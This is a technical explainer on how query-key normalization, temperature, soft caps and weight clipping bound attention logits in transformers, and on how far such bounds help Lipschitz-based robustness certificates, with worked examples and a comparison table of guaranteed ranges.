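# Bounding attention logits with query-key normalization and temperature, and what it contributes to certificates

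## Attention logits, sensitivity and certificates

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, fragments of words or patches of an image. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention lets one token's vector draw on the others by taking a weighted average over the tokens in the sequence, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. The attention logits are the numbers that the softmax function converts into these weights, which are positive and add up to one.

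The basic attention design does not limit how large the logits can grow, and large logits can destabilize training. Many developers therefore normalize the vectors that go into the logits, cap the logits themselves, or clip the learned weights that produce them. Bounding the logits might also make it possible to limit how strongly attention can react to a change in its input. Such limits are hard to obtain for attention, but a proof that a small change in the input cannot change a network's output by much needs one for each part of the network.

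### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention on which later models build. A layer runs several attention heads side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Take one token's query q and the keys k₁, …, kₙ and values v₁, …, vₙ of the tokens it may attend to. The head then computes

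- the logits, sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d, where d is the head dimension (the number of entries in a query or key);
- the attention weights, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σₗ exp(sₗ/T), which is the softmax at temperature T;
- the output, y = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

In the standard design, T is 1. The division by √d was an early way to restrain logits. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so it typically grows like √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small, which slows learning. Under the independence and variance assumptions, dividing by √d sets the typical size of a logit, but it does not bound the largest one.

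A small example has d = 4, a query q = (1, 1, 1, 1), and three tokens whose values are single numbers.

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product | Logit | Weight | Weight with logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The output is 0.665 × 10 − 0.090 × 10, or about 5.75. Doubling the logits, either with a query of (2, 2, 2, 2) or a temperature of one half, sharpens the attention. The first token's weight rises to 0.867 and the output to 8.51. The length of a query or key therefore scales the logits just as the temperature does, so fixing the temperature alone does not limit how sharp attention can get.

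Lowering the temperature makes attention weights more sensitive to changes in the logits when the top tokens are tied, and less sensitive when one token leads clearly. If two tokens have equal logits and the third lies far below, the top two each get a weight of 0.50. Raising one of their logits by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 increases the favoured token's weight to 0.55 at temperature 1 and to 0.88 at temperature 0.1. In the table, token 1 leads clearly. Lowering its logit by 0.1 and raising token 2's by 0.1 reduces token 1's weight by 0.04 at temperature 1 and by 0.0003 at temperature 0.1. Much of what follows depends on whether a proof can use a clear preference or has to allow for a tie.

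### Lipschitz bounds

The usual way to put a number on sensitivity is a Lipschitz bound. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where the bars denote (here and below) Euclidean length. The bound is global if the inequality holds for all inputs whatever, and local if it holds only while x and y stay within some stated region. The function x² has no global bound, since its slope 2x grows without limit, but between −3 and 3 it has the local bound 6.

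The softmax does have a global bound on its sensitivity. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the bound is 1/(2T) at temperature T, half the constant assumed in much of the earlier work, and that no smaller bound holds. Near-ties between two tokens, with all others negligible, come closest to it. In the tie above, the weights moved 0.498 times as far as the logits at temperature 1, where the bound is 0.5, and 3.8 times as far at temperature 0.1, where the bound is 5.

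This does not extend to attention as a whole, because the softmax takes logits as input, and each logit is a product of two vectors that both depend on the attention input, so it behaves more like x² than like a straight line. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), collects several local bounds for dot-product attention. These bounds grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence, and no global bound exists.

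A bound for a whole network comes from the bounds for its layers. If f stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a factor of L₁, and g by at most L₂, then the composition g(f(x)) has bound L₁L₂. The bound for a sum of two functions is the sum of their bounds. Each transformer layer adds some function φ(x) to its input x, so its bound is 1 plus the bound of φ. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with two such additions each. Even if every φ had a bound of 1, the product over the 24 additions would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million.

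Such products are pessimistic because they assume that the change each layer amplifies most comes out in the direction the next layer amplifies most. One loose factor also loosens the whole product, and attention has no finite factor unless its inputs are bounded. For example, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a Lipschitz bound of max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) for a variant of attention that divides the dot products by d instead of √d. The bound is 1 when queries, keys and values have unit norm, and it rises to 10 if the norm of the queries rises to 10.

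### From a bound to a certified radius

A certificate is a proved statement that an output cannot change by more than a stated amount for any input in a stated set. For a classifier, which gives every class a number and picks the class with the largest, the natural certificate is a radius: no change of the input smaller than this can alter the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived it from the Lipschitz bound L and the margin, meaning the gap between the top output and the runner-up:

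certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The √2 comes from the output change that shrinks the margin most. An input change of length r can move the output vector by at most Lr. If that full movement lowers the top output and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, Lr/√2 each, the margin shrinks by √2 · Lr.

With a margin of 2 and a bound of 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14. With a bound of 10,000, it is about 0.00014. In an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the smallest possible change to a single pixel is about 0.004, so the certificate from the larger bound is correct but covers only the original image. Tsuzuku and colleagues complained that earlier certificates from global bounds were also smaller than the smallest possible change to an image, even for small networks.

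A large margin alone does not make a classifier robust either. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the margin of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one picture. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz bound for that network must exceed 100. A classifier designed to keep its bound at 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture. The L in the formula must also be a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way of estimating how much a weight matrix stretches its input, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius falsely large.

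### Quadratic constraints

A Lipschitz bound reduces a layer to one number. A quadratic constraint keeps more information about the layer. It is an inequality, containing at most products of two variables, that a nonlinear layer's inputs and outputs always satisfy. The easiest case is the rectifier z = max(x, 0), a common building block of neural networks. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) observes that it is equivalent to the conditions z(z − x) = 0, z ≥ x and z ≥ 0. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces the network's nonlinear functions with such constraints. Anything proved about every set of numbers that satisfies the constraints also holds for the real network, because the network satisfies them too. The proof is found by solving a semidefinite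 program, an optimization problem over matrices that standard software solves efficiently. In its simplest form, the program treats each product of two variables as an entry in a matrix, which makes every quadratic inequality linear. It also requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that any matrix of actual products meets. The resulting bound on the output is valid but may be loose.

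Some of these constraints hold for all inputs, and others only within a bounded region. The graph of tanh always lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) tightens this constraint for inputs between −v and v by raising the slope of the lower line from 0 to tanh(v)/v. That slope is 0.76 for v = 1 and 0.20 for v = 5, and it approaches 0 as v grows. Using the tighter constraint requires first establishing that the inputs stay in the interval, so the paper assumes bounds at the first layer and computes the resulting bounds at each later layer.

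Some constraints on the softmax hold for all inputs, and others only on an interval. Fazlyab and colleagues give one that holds everywhere (the softmax's slope lies between 0 and 1), and Nair derives a tighter one from the constant 1/2. A closer description has to deal with the exponential inside the softmax, and no straight line stays above an exponential for all inputs. A chord stays above it only between the chord's endpoints. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses such chords to build certificates for single attention heads. The method first computes an interval for every logit over a given set of inputs. The length of this interval, called the logit width, is how far the logit can move as the input varies within the set. The logit intervals then give intervals for the logarithms of the attention weights, which are at most twice as long as the largest logit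 width. On an interval of length w, the chord overshoots the exponential by at most w²/8 of the largest weight possible there. That is about an eighth of one percent for w = 0.1 and a half for w = 2.

Here a limit on the logits could become a precondition for a certificate. A head has logit range B if every logit lies between −B and B for every possible input. Constraints that are valid on that interval then hold whatever the earlier layers do, and no logit width can exceed 2B. This helps less when B is large. A range of 10 still permits a width of 20, for which the chord is useless, and a verifier that computes the intervals for a small change of input may well find far narrower ones without using B.

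### Robust and provably robust

A model is robust at an input if every sufficiently small change to the input leaves its output unchanged or nearly unchanged. It is certifiable if we can prove this by computation. Brau and colleagues stress that the two properties are logically independent. Training on heavily altered data can make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove that it is. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but if its margins are small, the certificates are small too and the model is fragile. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct, since a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius.

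Ataei defines a certificate for an attention head as a number that the worst case provably cannot exceed. It is sound if it never underestimates the worst case, and useful only if it does not overestimate it by much. Without a guarantee on the size of the overestimate, a small certified radius could mean either that the method is loose or that the model is fragile. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate these causes for an image classifier with no special training. They estimated that their computed Lipschitz bound was about 40 times the true global constant. The step from the global constant to the local one accounted for a further factor of about 1.1, and the step from there to the smallest change with which an attack succeeded accounted for about 1.8. These are estimates, since nobody could compute the true constants exactly, but they suggest that most of the shortfall came from multiplying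 layer bounds and rather little from the behaviour of the network.

The shortfall is worse for transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older image models on which most of this work began, and they consider Lipschitz control in transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. Limiting the logits might help, either by making attention less sensitive or by making it easier to prove how insensitive it already is. It might also do harm, because the sharp attention in the three-token example came from larger logits, and a head that cannot produce them may be unable to single out the token it needs. We therefore need to know both how much easier bounded logits make it to prove robustness and how much they reduce the model's capability.

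## The devices that limit logits and the range each one guarantees

A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. A logit is therefore

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d_h,

where d_h is the head dimension, with a subscript to keep it apart from D, the width of a token's full vector. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logit cannot exceed ‖q‖‖k‖/√d_h in size. Standard attention leaves both lengths free.

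Some devices for limiting logits fix the range B by design, before training. In others, B depends on learned parameters, and anyone who has the trained model can use them to compute a range that holds for every input. A certificate can rest on either kind of range, but not on the largest logit observed in a sample of text or images, because another input may produce a larger one.

### Unit length and a learned scale

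Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, introduced QK normalization to improve machine translation for languages with little training data. They divide each head's queries and keys by their own lengths, which turns the dot product into a cosine, and multiply by a learned scale g:

s = g · (q·k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖).

The bound is B = g, and 1/g acts as the temperature. Henry and colleagues suspected that unbounded dot products let one token take nearly all the attention. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so 760, 752 and 750 give exactly the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. In both cases the first token gets 0.9996 of the attention, even though 760 is little more than one percent larger than 750. The bound therefore matters because it keeps any two logits within 2B of each other.

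If cosines were used directly as logits, they would differ by at most 2, so no token could receive more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. Henry and colleagues considered such differences too small for a model to ignore irrelevant words. They therefore start the multiplier g at log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. In their five translation tasks, L ran from 72 to 79 tokens, so g started between 12.3 and 12.6. Training then changes g, so the final range depends on its learned value.

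Fixing the temperature at T instead gives a range of 1/T, which is known beforehand. Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, tested a fixed temperature without normalization by multiplying the logits of ordinary attention by 0.5. Those logits are unbounded, and scaling them does not bound them.

A compromise is to learn the temperature but stop it from falling too low. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer V2*, did this for image models of up to 3 billion parameters, after finding that a few pairs of pixels frequently dominated the attention in large models. Their logit for pixels i and j is

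sᵢⱼ = cos(qᵢ, kⱼ)/τ + βᵢⱼ,

where each head in each layer learns its own temperature τ, which has to stay above 0.01. The term βᵢⱼ is a position bias, a number that depends only on where the two pixels lie relative to each other. The cosine term stays below 100 in size, so B is 100 plus the largest bias. A small network computes the biases from the relative coordinates. An attention window of a given size contains finitely many coordinates, so the largest bias is easy to find for a trained model, but a larger window brings in new coordinates and possibly larger biases.

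*Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024), which describes an image generator with the same kind of attention, reports that a significant number of the learned scales 1/τ reached the limit of 100 during training. When the developers learned the scale directly, without the exponential formula and limit that Liu and colleagues use, it typically settled between 5 and 50. This version guarantees no range in advance, but it ended with smaller ranges than the limit would have allowed. Those ranges are just as valid for a certificate, because the scales no longer change after training.

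The range can also depend on the length of the input. *TransNeXt* (2023), an image model, multiplies the cosine by τ log N, where N is the number of tokens and τ is here a learned multiplier that starts at 1/0.24, or about 4.2. If the logarithm is natural, the logits start within ±29 for 1,000 tokens and ±48 for 100,000, before any position bias is added. A certificate would therefore need a fixed number of tokens, or at least a maximum.

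### Root-mean-square normalization and its gains

Language models more often normalize the root-mean-square (RMS) size of a vector, meaning the square root of the average of its squared entries. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write the usual form for a query as

q̂ = γ ⊙ q / √(mean(q²) + ε),

and treat keys in the same way with gains of their own. Here γ is a list of learned gains, one for each of the d_h entries, the symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

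With all gains at 1, the squared entries of q̂ add up to at most d_h, so its length is at most √d_h. The constant ε only makes the vector slightly shorter. Two such vectors have a dot product of at most d_h, and dividing by √d_h leaves

B = √d_h.

This is 8 for a head dimension of 64 and about 11.3 for 128. Apart from ε, the result is the same as unit-length normalization with the scale g fixed at √d_h.

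The gains can widen this range. If every gain is 3, queries and keys are each three times as long and the range is nine times as large, about 102 at head dimension 128. A single large gain can widen the range just as much. Suppose one entry has a gain of 3 in both the query and the key, and the other 127 entries have gains of 1. Two vectors that point the same way produce a logit of 136/√128, or about 12, if they spread their length evenly over all entries, and about 102 if they put all of it into the amplified entry. Han and colleagues estimate the length of a normalized query by the length of its list of gains, which is accurate when the length is spread evenly, and they note that the actual length also depends on the vector's direction. A proof has to cover the worst direction, so the range it guarantees is √d_h times the largest query gain times the largest key gain.

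Rotary position encoding, which many language models apply between the normalization and the dot product, does not change this bound. It rotates pairs of entries in each query or key by angles that depend on the token's position, and rotation preserves length. A learned bias vector in the query or key projection does not affect the range either if the normalization comes after it. Any term the model adds to the logits themselves, such as the position bias in Swin Transformer V2, extends the range by its largest magnitude. Rybakov and colleagues use layer normalization instead of the RMS form. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the entries, and many versions add a learned shift after the gains. With such a shift, the bound on the vector's length must include the length of the shift.

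Published recipes also differ in how they scale the dot product, and this changes the range as much as large gains do. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a language model with 430 million parameters that multiplies the dot product of the normalized vectors by one learned gain, which starts at 1, and does not divide by √d_h. The range is d_h times the gain. The model's heads have dimension 64, so the range starts at 64, whereas the usual formula, which divides by √d_h, would give 8.

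*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* divides by d_h instead of √d_h in its variant of attention. If queries and keys have an RMS size of at most 1, their dot product is at most d_h, so B = 1 at any head dimension. The logits are then cosines or smaller in magnitude, and the ratio of two attention weights is at most 7.4, the limit that Henry and colleagues wanted to avoid. Gains widen the range in the same proportion as before, so gains of 3 on both queries and keys raise B to 9.

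### Normalizing each head or the whole layer

The range of √d_h requires headwise normalization, which gives each head's query and key a fixed length. Layerwise normalization concatenates the query vectors of all heads and normalizes the result, and does the same with the keys. This fixes only the total length, so an individual head's query or key can have any length up to that total.

Take 32 query heads and 32 key heads of dimension 128. The joined vector has 4,096 entries and, with unit gains, a length of at most √4,096 = 64. If the heads share this length equally, each has a query of length √128, just as with headwise normalization. But nothing prevents one head from taking all of it. That head's query and key can then both have length 64, so its logits can reach 64 × 64 / √128, or about 362. In general, with n_q query heads and n_k key heads,

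B = √(n_q · n_k) · √d_h.

In many models, several query heads share one key head to save memory. This lowers the layerwise range, because the joined key vector is shorter. The layerwise range is 181 with 32 query heads and 8 key heads. The headwise range is 11.3 with or without sharing.

*Transformers without Tears* (Nguyen and Salazar, 2019) proposed ScaleNorm, which rescales each full-width vector to one learned length before the model splits it into heads. Henry and colleagues contrasted this with their own method, which normalizes only queries and keys, after the split.

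### The soft cap

A soft cap leaves the queries and keys alone and squashes the logit. Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, used an early form in a network that plans a route through a set of cities by choosing one city after another. They replaced each logit u with C tanh(u), so that the network would not become too sure of one choice and would keep exploring other routes. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind adopted the idea for the attention layers of a language model in *Gemma 2* (2024), in the form

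s → c · tanh(s/c), with c = 50.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the range is B = c for all inputs and weights. Dividing by c inside the tanh leaves small logits nearly unchanged, whereas the form that Bello and colleagues used multiplies them by about C. With c = 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9, 50 becomes 38, and 100 becomes 48.

No learned gain follows the cap, so training cannot widen the range. Only a term added after the cap could widen it. The mask that sets a logit to minus infinity for tokens the head may not attend to is one such term, but it is harmless. It has to come after the cap because tanh would turn minus infinity into −c and give the forbidden token some weight.

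The cap does not limit the queries and keys. Su (2025), in *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey*, reports that in his own tests the logits before the cap could still grow without limit, and he concludes that the cap only moves the problem elsewhere. This matters less for a certificate, because the softmax receives only the capped values. But the growth still affects what the head can express. Logits of 500 and 1,000 both become 50 to within a millionth, so the head loses a strong preference for one token over another.

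Rybakov and colleagues combined the cap with QK normalization. Their heads have dimension 64, so normalization with unit gains already limits the logits to 8, and a cap of 50 lowers that limit only to 7.9. Once the largest query gain times the largest key gain exceeds about 6, normalization alone allows logits beyond 50, but the cap still keeps them within 50.

### QK-Clip and limits seen only in training

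QK-Clip changes the weights during training and does not alter the finished model's formula. Su and his colleagues developed it for Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters, and describe the model's design in *Kimi K2* (2025). They trained the model with the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and logits grew out of control more often under Muon than under the more common AdamW.

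1. During each training step, record the largest logit S that each head produces on the current batch of text.
2. Let the optimizer update the weights as usual.
3. If a head's S exceeds a threshold, which was 100 for Kimi K2, compute the factor 100/S and multiply that head's query and key matrices each by its square root.

If the largest logit was 400, the factor is 1/4, so both matrices shrink by half and every logit of that head falls to a quarter of its previous value.

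The threshold does not guarantee a range for the logits on unseen inputs. Suppose the largest logit in a batch comes from a query and key with a cosine of 0.2, and clipping reduces it to 100. An input that produces a query and key of the same lengths but pointing in the same direction would have a logit of 500. Even for the current batch, the limit is only approximate, because S is computed from the weights before the optimizer's update and the rescaling applies to the weights after it. The rule also depends on the largest logit, not the largest absolute value, so a logit of −1,000 does not trigger it.

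Other developers have loosened the procedure further. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large language model, describes checking and clipping only every 10 steps, with a threshold of 100 that rises to 200 for the training stage on long texts. Repeated clipping had shrunk the key weights shared by several heads towards zero faster than training could restore them, so the developers changed how the factor is split between the query and key sides. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) sets each head's threshold at 1.1 times the largest logit seen in the first 10 steps of further training. These are sensible ways to control training, but a threshold taken from observed logits cannot be a premise in a proof.

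The Kimi Team chose clipping partly because they considered QK normalization incompatible with multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a short compressed vector for each past token instead of its full keys. The full keys that normalization would need are therefore unavailable when the model generates text. Han and colleagues showed that the model can get the same result without them. RMS normalization divides each key by its RMS size and multiplies it by fixed gains. The model can apply the gains to the query instead and store the RMS size, which is one number per token for each group of heads that shares a key. This gives the same logits as normalizing the full keys, apart from rounding, and slowed generation by less than 2 percent in their measurements.

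Han and colleagues normalize the rotary part of each query and key separately from the rest. With 128 ordinary entries, 64 rotary entries and unit gains, the two parts of the dot product are at most 128 and 64 in magnitude. Dividing their sum by √192 keeps each logit between −13.9 and 13.9, the same range as normalizing all 192 entries together. The method can therefore bound the logits of a model with latent attention for every input, with little loss of speed.

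### What normalized block inputs already guarantee

Most transformers normalize each token's vector x before it enters the attention block, whether or not they do anything to queries and keys afterwards. This already makes the range finite. Su derives the limit from the spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For queries xᵢW_q and keys xⱼW_k,

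|q·k| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖.

The spectral norm of the product W_qW_kᵀ can replace the last two factors and is never larger than their product. RMS normalization with unit gains gives x a length of at most √D, so

B = D · ‖W_qW_kᵀ‖ / √d_h.

With a width of D = 4,096, a head dimension of 128 and a spectral norm of 1, B is about 362. Headwise QK normalization with unit gains lowers B by a factor of D/d_h = 32, to 11.3. The range here is already finite without QK normalization.

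Layerwise normalization with 32 heads also gives a range of 362, because in both cases a single head can receive a vector of length 64 on each side. If training raises the spectral norm of the product to 10, the range from normalized inputs grows to about 3,620, but the layerwise range stays at 362 unless its gains grow.

Projection biases also loosen the range that normalized inputs guarantee, because the model adds them after normalization and doesn't normalize the resulting queries and keys. The MUON-RT study measured the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model without QK normalization, on 24 prompts. The largest was about 4,800, and between 26 and 28 heads exceeded 100. The study attributes these large logits to the query and key biases, in heads that direct much of their attention to a few tokens, usually at the start of the text, regardless of content. Any valid bound on this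 model's logits must therefore be at least about 4,800.

In blocks that do not normalize their inputs, QK normalization makes the range of the logits finite. Rybakov and colleagues tested such a block, moving the normalization from before the query, key and value projections to after them. Without normalization after the projections, the logits would have no fixed bound and would grow with the square of the input's norm.

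When the inputs do have a fixed size, limiting the spectral norms of the weights also limits the logits. Rybakov and colleagues include one such method in their comparison, σReparam, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2023. It divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies the result by a learned number that starts at 1. With learned numbers a for the query matrix and b for the key matrix, the range is abD/√d_h, or 362 at the start in the example above. Because a and b may grow during training, the design does not fix the final range, but it can be computed from the trained weights. A hard ceiling on the spectral norms would fix the range in advance. Su considered clipping the spectral norms of the query and key matrices directly, but judged it too indirect a remedy for large logits and thought it would take considerable computation.

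### Keeping the information in vector length

All forms of QK normalization discard the lengths of queries and keys, and two recent proposals try to preserve some of the information in those lengths. A longer query sharpens its own token's attention, and a longer key raises its token's logit for every query that points in a similar direction.

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, normalize only the keys. Their logit is

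s = q·k / ‖k‖ = ‖q‖ cos θ,

with no further scaling. They want each token to control the sharpness of its own attention, but they do not want a token with a long key to draw attention away from all others. The logit can be as large as the query is long, so QUEST gives no fixed range of its own. In a network with normalized block inputs, the query's length is at most √D · ‖W_q‖, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and a spectral norm of 1. This is well below 362, and it grows in proportion to one weight matrix, not to the product of two. It remains at the mercy of the query weights, however, and in a network without normalized inputs there is no finite range at all.

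Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, object that QK normalization makes a vector and its double indistinguishable, except for a slight effect of ε. Their alternative, QK-MAP, replaces the block input x by periodic features before computing queries and keys:

Φ(x) = [cos(xW_p + b), sin(xW_p + b)],

where W_p and b are learned and the cosine and sine apply to each of m entries. For each entry the squares of the cosine and the sine add up to 1, so Φ(x) always has length √m, however long x is. Doubling x changes the angles and therefore the pattern of the features, so the model can still tell the two inputs apart.

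The fixed length applies to the features and not to the queries and keys, which the model obtains by multiplying Φ(x) by learned matrices W_Q and W_K. The range is therefore

B = m · ‖W_QW_Kᵀ‖ / √d_h.

In the main configuration m is D/2, which gives a bound of 181 at width 4,096 and spectral norm 1, half the range that normalized block inputs give. QK-MAP's guarantee is closer to that of normalized inputs than to that of QK normalization, because growing weights can loosen it without limit. The models that Tao and colleagues compare across sizes use a variant with a learned residual path, and the bound would also have to include whatever that path adds to the features. Fixing the length of the features does not determine how fast their direction changes as x changes. That rate depends on W_p and affects how sensitive the logits are within their range.

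### The ranges side by side

The numbers in the table are for a width of 4,096, 32 query heads and 32 key heads of dimension 128, gains and spectral norms of 1, and no biases.

| Device | Range B | Does it hold for unseen inputs? | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, block inputs not normalized | Infinite | – | – |
| None, block inputs normalized | D‖W_qW_kᵀ‖/√d_h = 362 | Yes | Query and key weights, projection biases, gains of the input normalization |
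| Unit length, learned scale g | g | Yes | Growth of g during training, position biases |
| Unit length, temperature above 0.01 | 100 plus the largest position bias | Yes, for a given window size | Larger windows with larger biases |
| Unit length, scale τ log N | τ log N | Yes, for a given number of tokens | Longer inputs, growth of τ, position biases |
| Headwise RMS normalization | √d_h = 11.3 | Yes | Gains, learned shifts, omitting the division by √d_h |
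| Layerwise RMS normalization | √(n_q n_k) · √d_h = 362 | Yes | Gains, learned shifts |
| RMS size at most 1, division by d_h | 1 | Yes | Gains |
| Soft cap | c, for example 50 | Yes | Only terms added after the cap |
| QK-Clip | None of its own; threshold of 100 on training batches | No | New inputs, weight updates, infrequent checks |
| σReparam, block inputs normalized | abD/√d_h = 362 | Yes | Learned multipliers a and b, projection biases |
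| QUEST, block inputs normalized | √D · ‖W_q‖ = 64 | Yes | Query weights and biases; infinite if block inputs are not normalized |
| QK-MAP without residual path | m‖W_QW_Kᵀ‖/√d_h = 181 | Yes | Query and key weights |

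## Mathematical results on how sensitive attention remains

Bounding the logits limits their size, but a certificate requires a bound on how much attention's output can change when its input changes. Neither bound implies the other, since a head with tiny logits can be extremely sensitive to its input, and one variant of attention has a global Lipschitz bound even though its logits are unbounded.

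### A token at zero

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound. They considered an input in which one token's vector is zero and the other tokens are large. In the simplest case, each token is a single number, the logit between tokens i and j is a·xᵢxⱼ for a fixed positive a, and the values are the tokens themselves.

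1. Set x₁ to 0. Every logit of token 1 is then 0, so the head gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n and returns their mean, x̄.
2. Change x₁ to a small number δ. The logit for token j becomes aδxⱼ, so the logits of widely spaced tokens quickly move apart.
3. The softmax responds by changing the weight of token j by about aδ(xⱼ − x̄)/n.
4. The output adds up these changes, each multiplied by its own xⱼ. The sum is aδ times the variance of the tokens. Token 1's own value has also changed, which adds δ/n.

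The output therefore moves a·Var(x) + 1/n times as far as the token does. This slope has no upper bound because the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart. With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, M and −M, the slope is 1 for M = 1, about 67 for M = 10 and about 6,667 for M = 100. For M = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 0.67.

The logits behind that output are only 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0001, well inside almost any range a designer might impose, but they change too quickly with the input. Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't help. The proof needs only three tokens, provided their size is unlimited, although Luo and colleagues, in one passage of their survey, attribute the lack of a bound to sequences having no maximum length.

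### Softmax slope, logit slope and value size

The output of a head is a weighted average of values, and it can change in two ways. If the values change and the weights stay the same, the average moves no further than the value that moved most. If the weights change and the values stay the same, the output moves by at most the product of

- the softmax slope, which is how far the weights move per unit change in the logits;
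- the logit slope, which is how far the logits move per unit change in the queries and keys;
- the value size, which is the length of the vectors that the weights multiply.

In the example with tokens 0, M and −M, the sensitivity grows with the square of M because the logit slope and the value size are both M.

The softmax slope is never a problem at temperature 1, because Nair's bound of 1/2 holds for all logits. Raising a token's logit changes its weight a at the rate a(1 − a), and raising the other logits changes it at rates whose absolute values also add up to a(1 − a). The total, 2a(1 − a), reaches its maximum of 1/2 at a = 1/2. So if no logit moves by more than 0.1, no weight moves by more than 0.05. Nair extends the result to every p-norm, including Euclidean length, the largest absolute entry and the sum of absolute entries.

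Limiting the range of the logits does little to lower the softmax slope unless the range is very small. If changes are measured by their largest entry, the slope reaches 1/2 when one logit exceeds all the others by ln(n − 1). For 1,000 tokens this gap is 6.9, which is possible when logits can lie anywhere between −3.5 and 3.5. If they must lie between −1 and 1, no weight can exceed 0.0073, and the slope measured in Euclidean length never exceeds the largest weight. But this protects only against changes to a few logits. If half of 1,000 equal logits rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, about 5 percent of the total weight moves from one half to the other, the same share as when one of two tied tokens rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1.

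That leaves the logit slope and the value size, and a device for limiting logits contributes to a Lipschitz bound mainly by limiting these.

### What each device limits

The logit q·k/√d_h changes fastest when the key moves in the direction of the query, and its slope is then ‖q‖/√d_h. A soft cap, c tanh(s/c), does not reduce this slope when the logit s is 0, because the cap has slope 1 there. The logit is 0 whenever the key is at right angles to the query, however long the query is. In a head of dimension 64 with a query of length 1,000, moving such a key by 0.1 in the query's direction raises the logit from 0 to 12.5 without a cap and to 12.2 with a cap of 50. Capping also leaves the slopes of 67 and 6,667 in the zero-token example unchanged, so capped attention has no global Lipschitz bound either. The cap does reduce sensitivity at large logits, and a cap of 50 has slope 0.07 at an uncapped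 logit of 100. This does not improve a bound for all inputs, which must also cover inputs with logits near 0.

QK normalization limits the slope of the logits as well as their range, because both depend on the lengths of the queries and keys. With headwise RMS normalization, unit gains and division by √d_h, a normalized key has a length of at most √d_h, so the logit's slope with respect to the normalized query is at most 1. Other gains change this bound to the largest query gain times the largest key gain. Layerwise normalization over 32 heads allows a slope of up to √32, or about 5.7, because one head may receive the key's whole length.

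Query-key normalization leaves the values unbounded, so attention's sensitivity still has no global bound. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and the values M and −M. Moving their logits apart by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.05M, which is 0.05 for M = 1 and 50 for M = 1,000. Sensitivity now grows in proportion to M rather than M². In most transformers, the normalization of the block inputs bounds the values. With unit gains, it keeps the length of each value to at most √D times the spectral norm of the value matrix.

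QUEST normalizes only the keys, so the logit's slope in the query is at most 1. Its slope in the key before normalization can be as large as ‖q‖/‖k‖, which is large when the query is long and the key is short. QK-Clip also reduces the logit slope of any head it clips, but it does not guarantee a limit on that slope.

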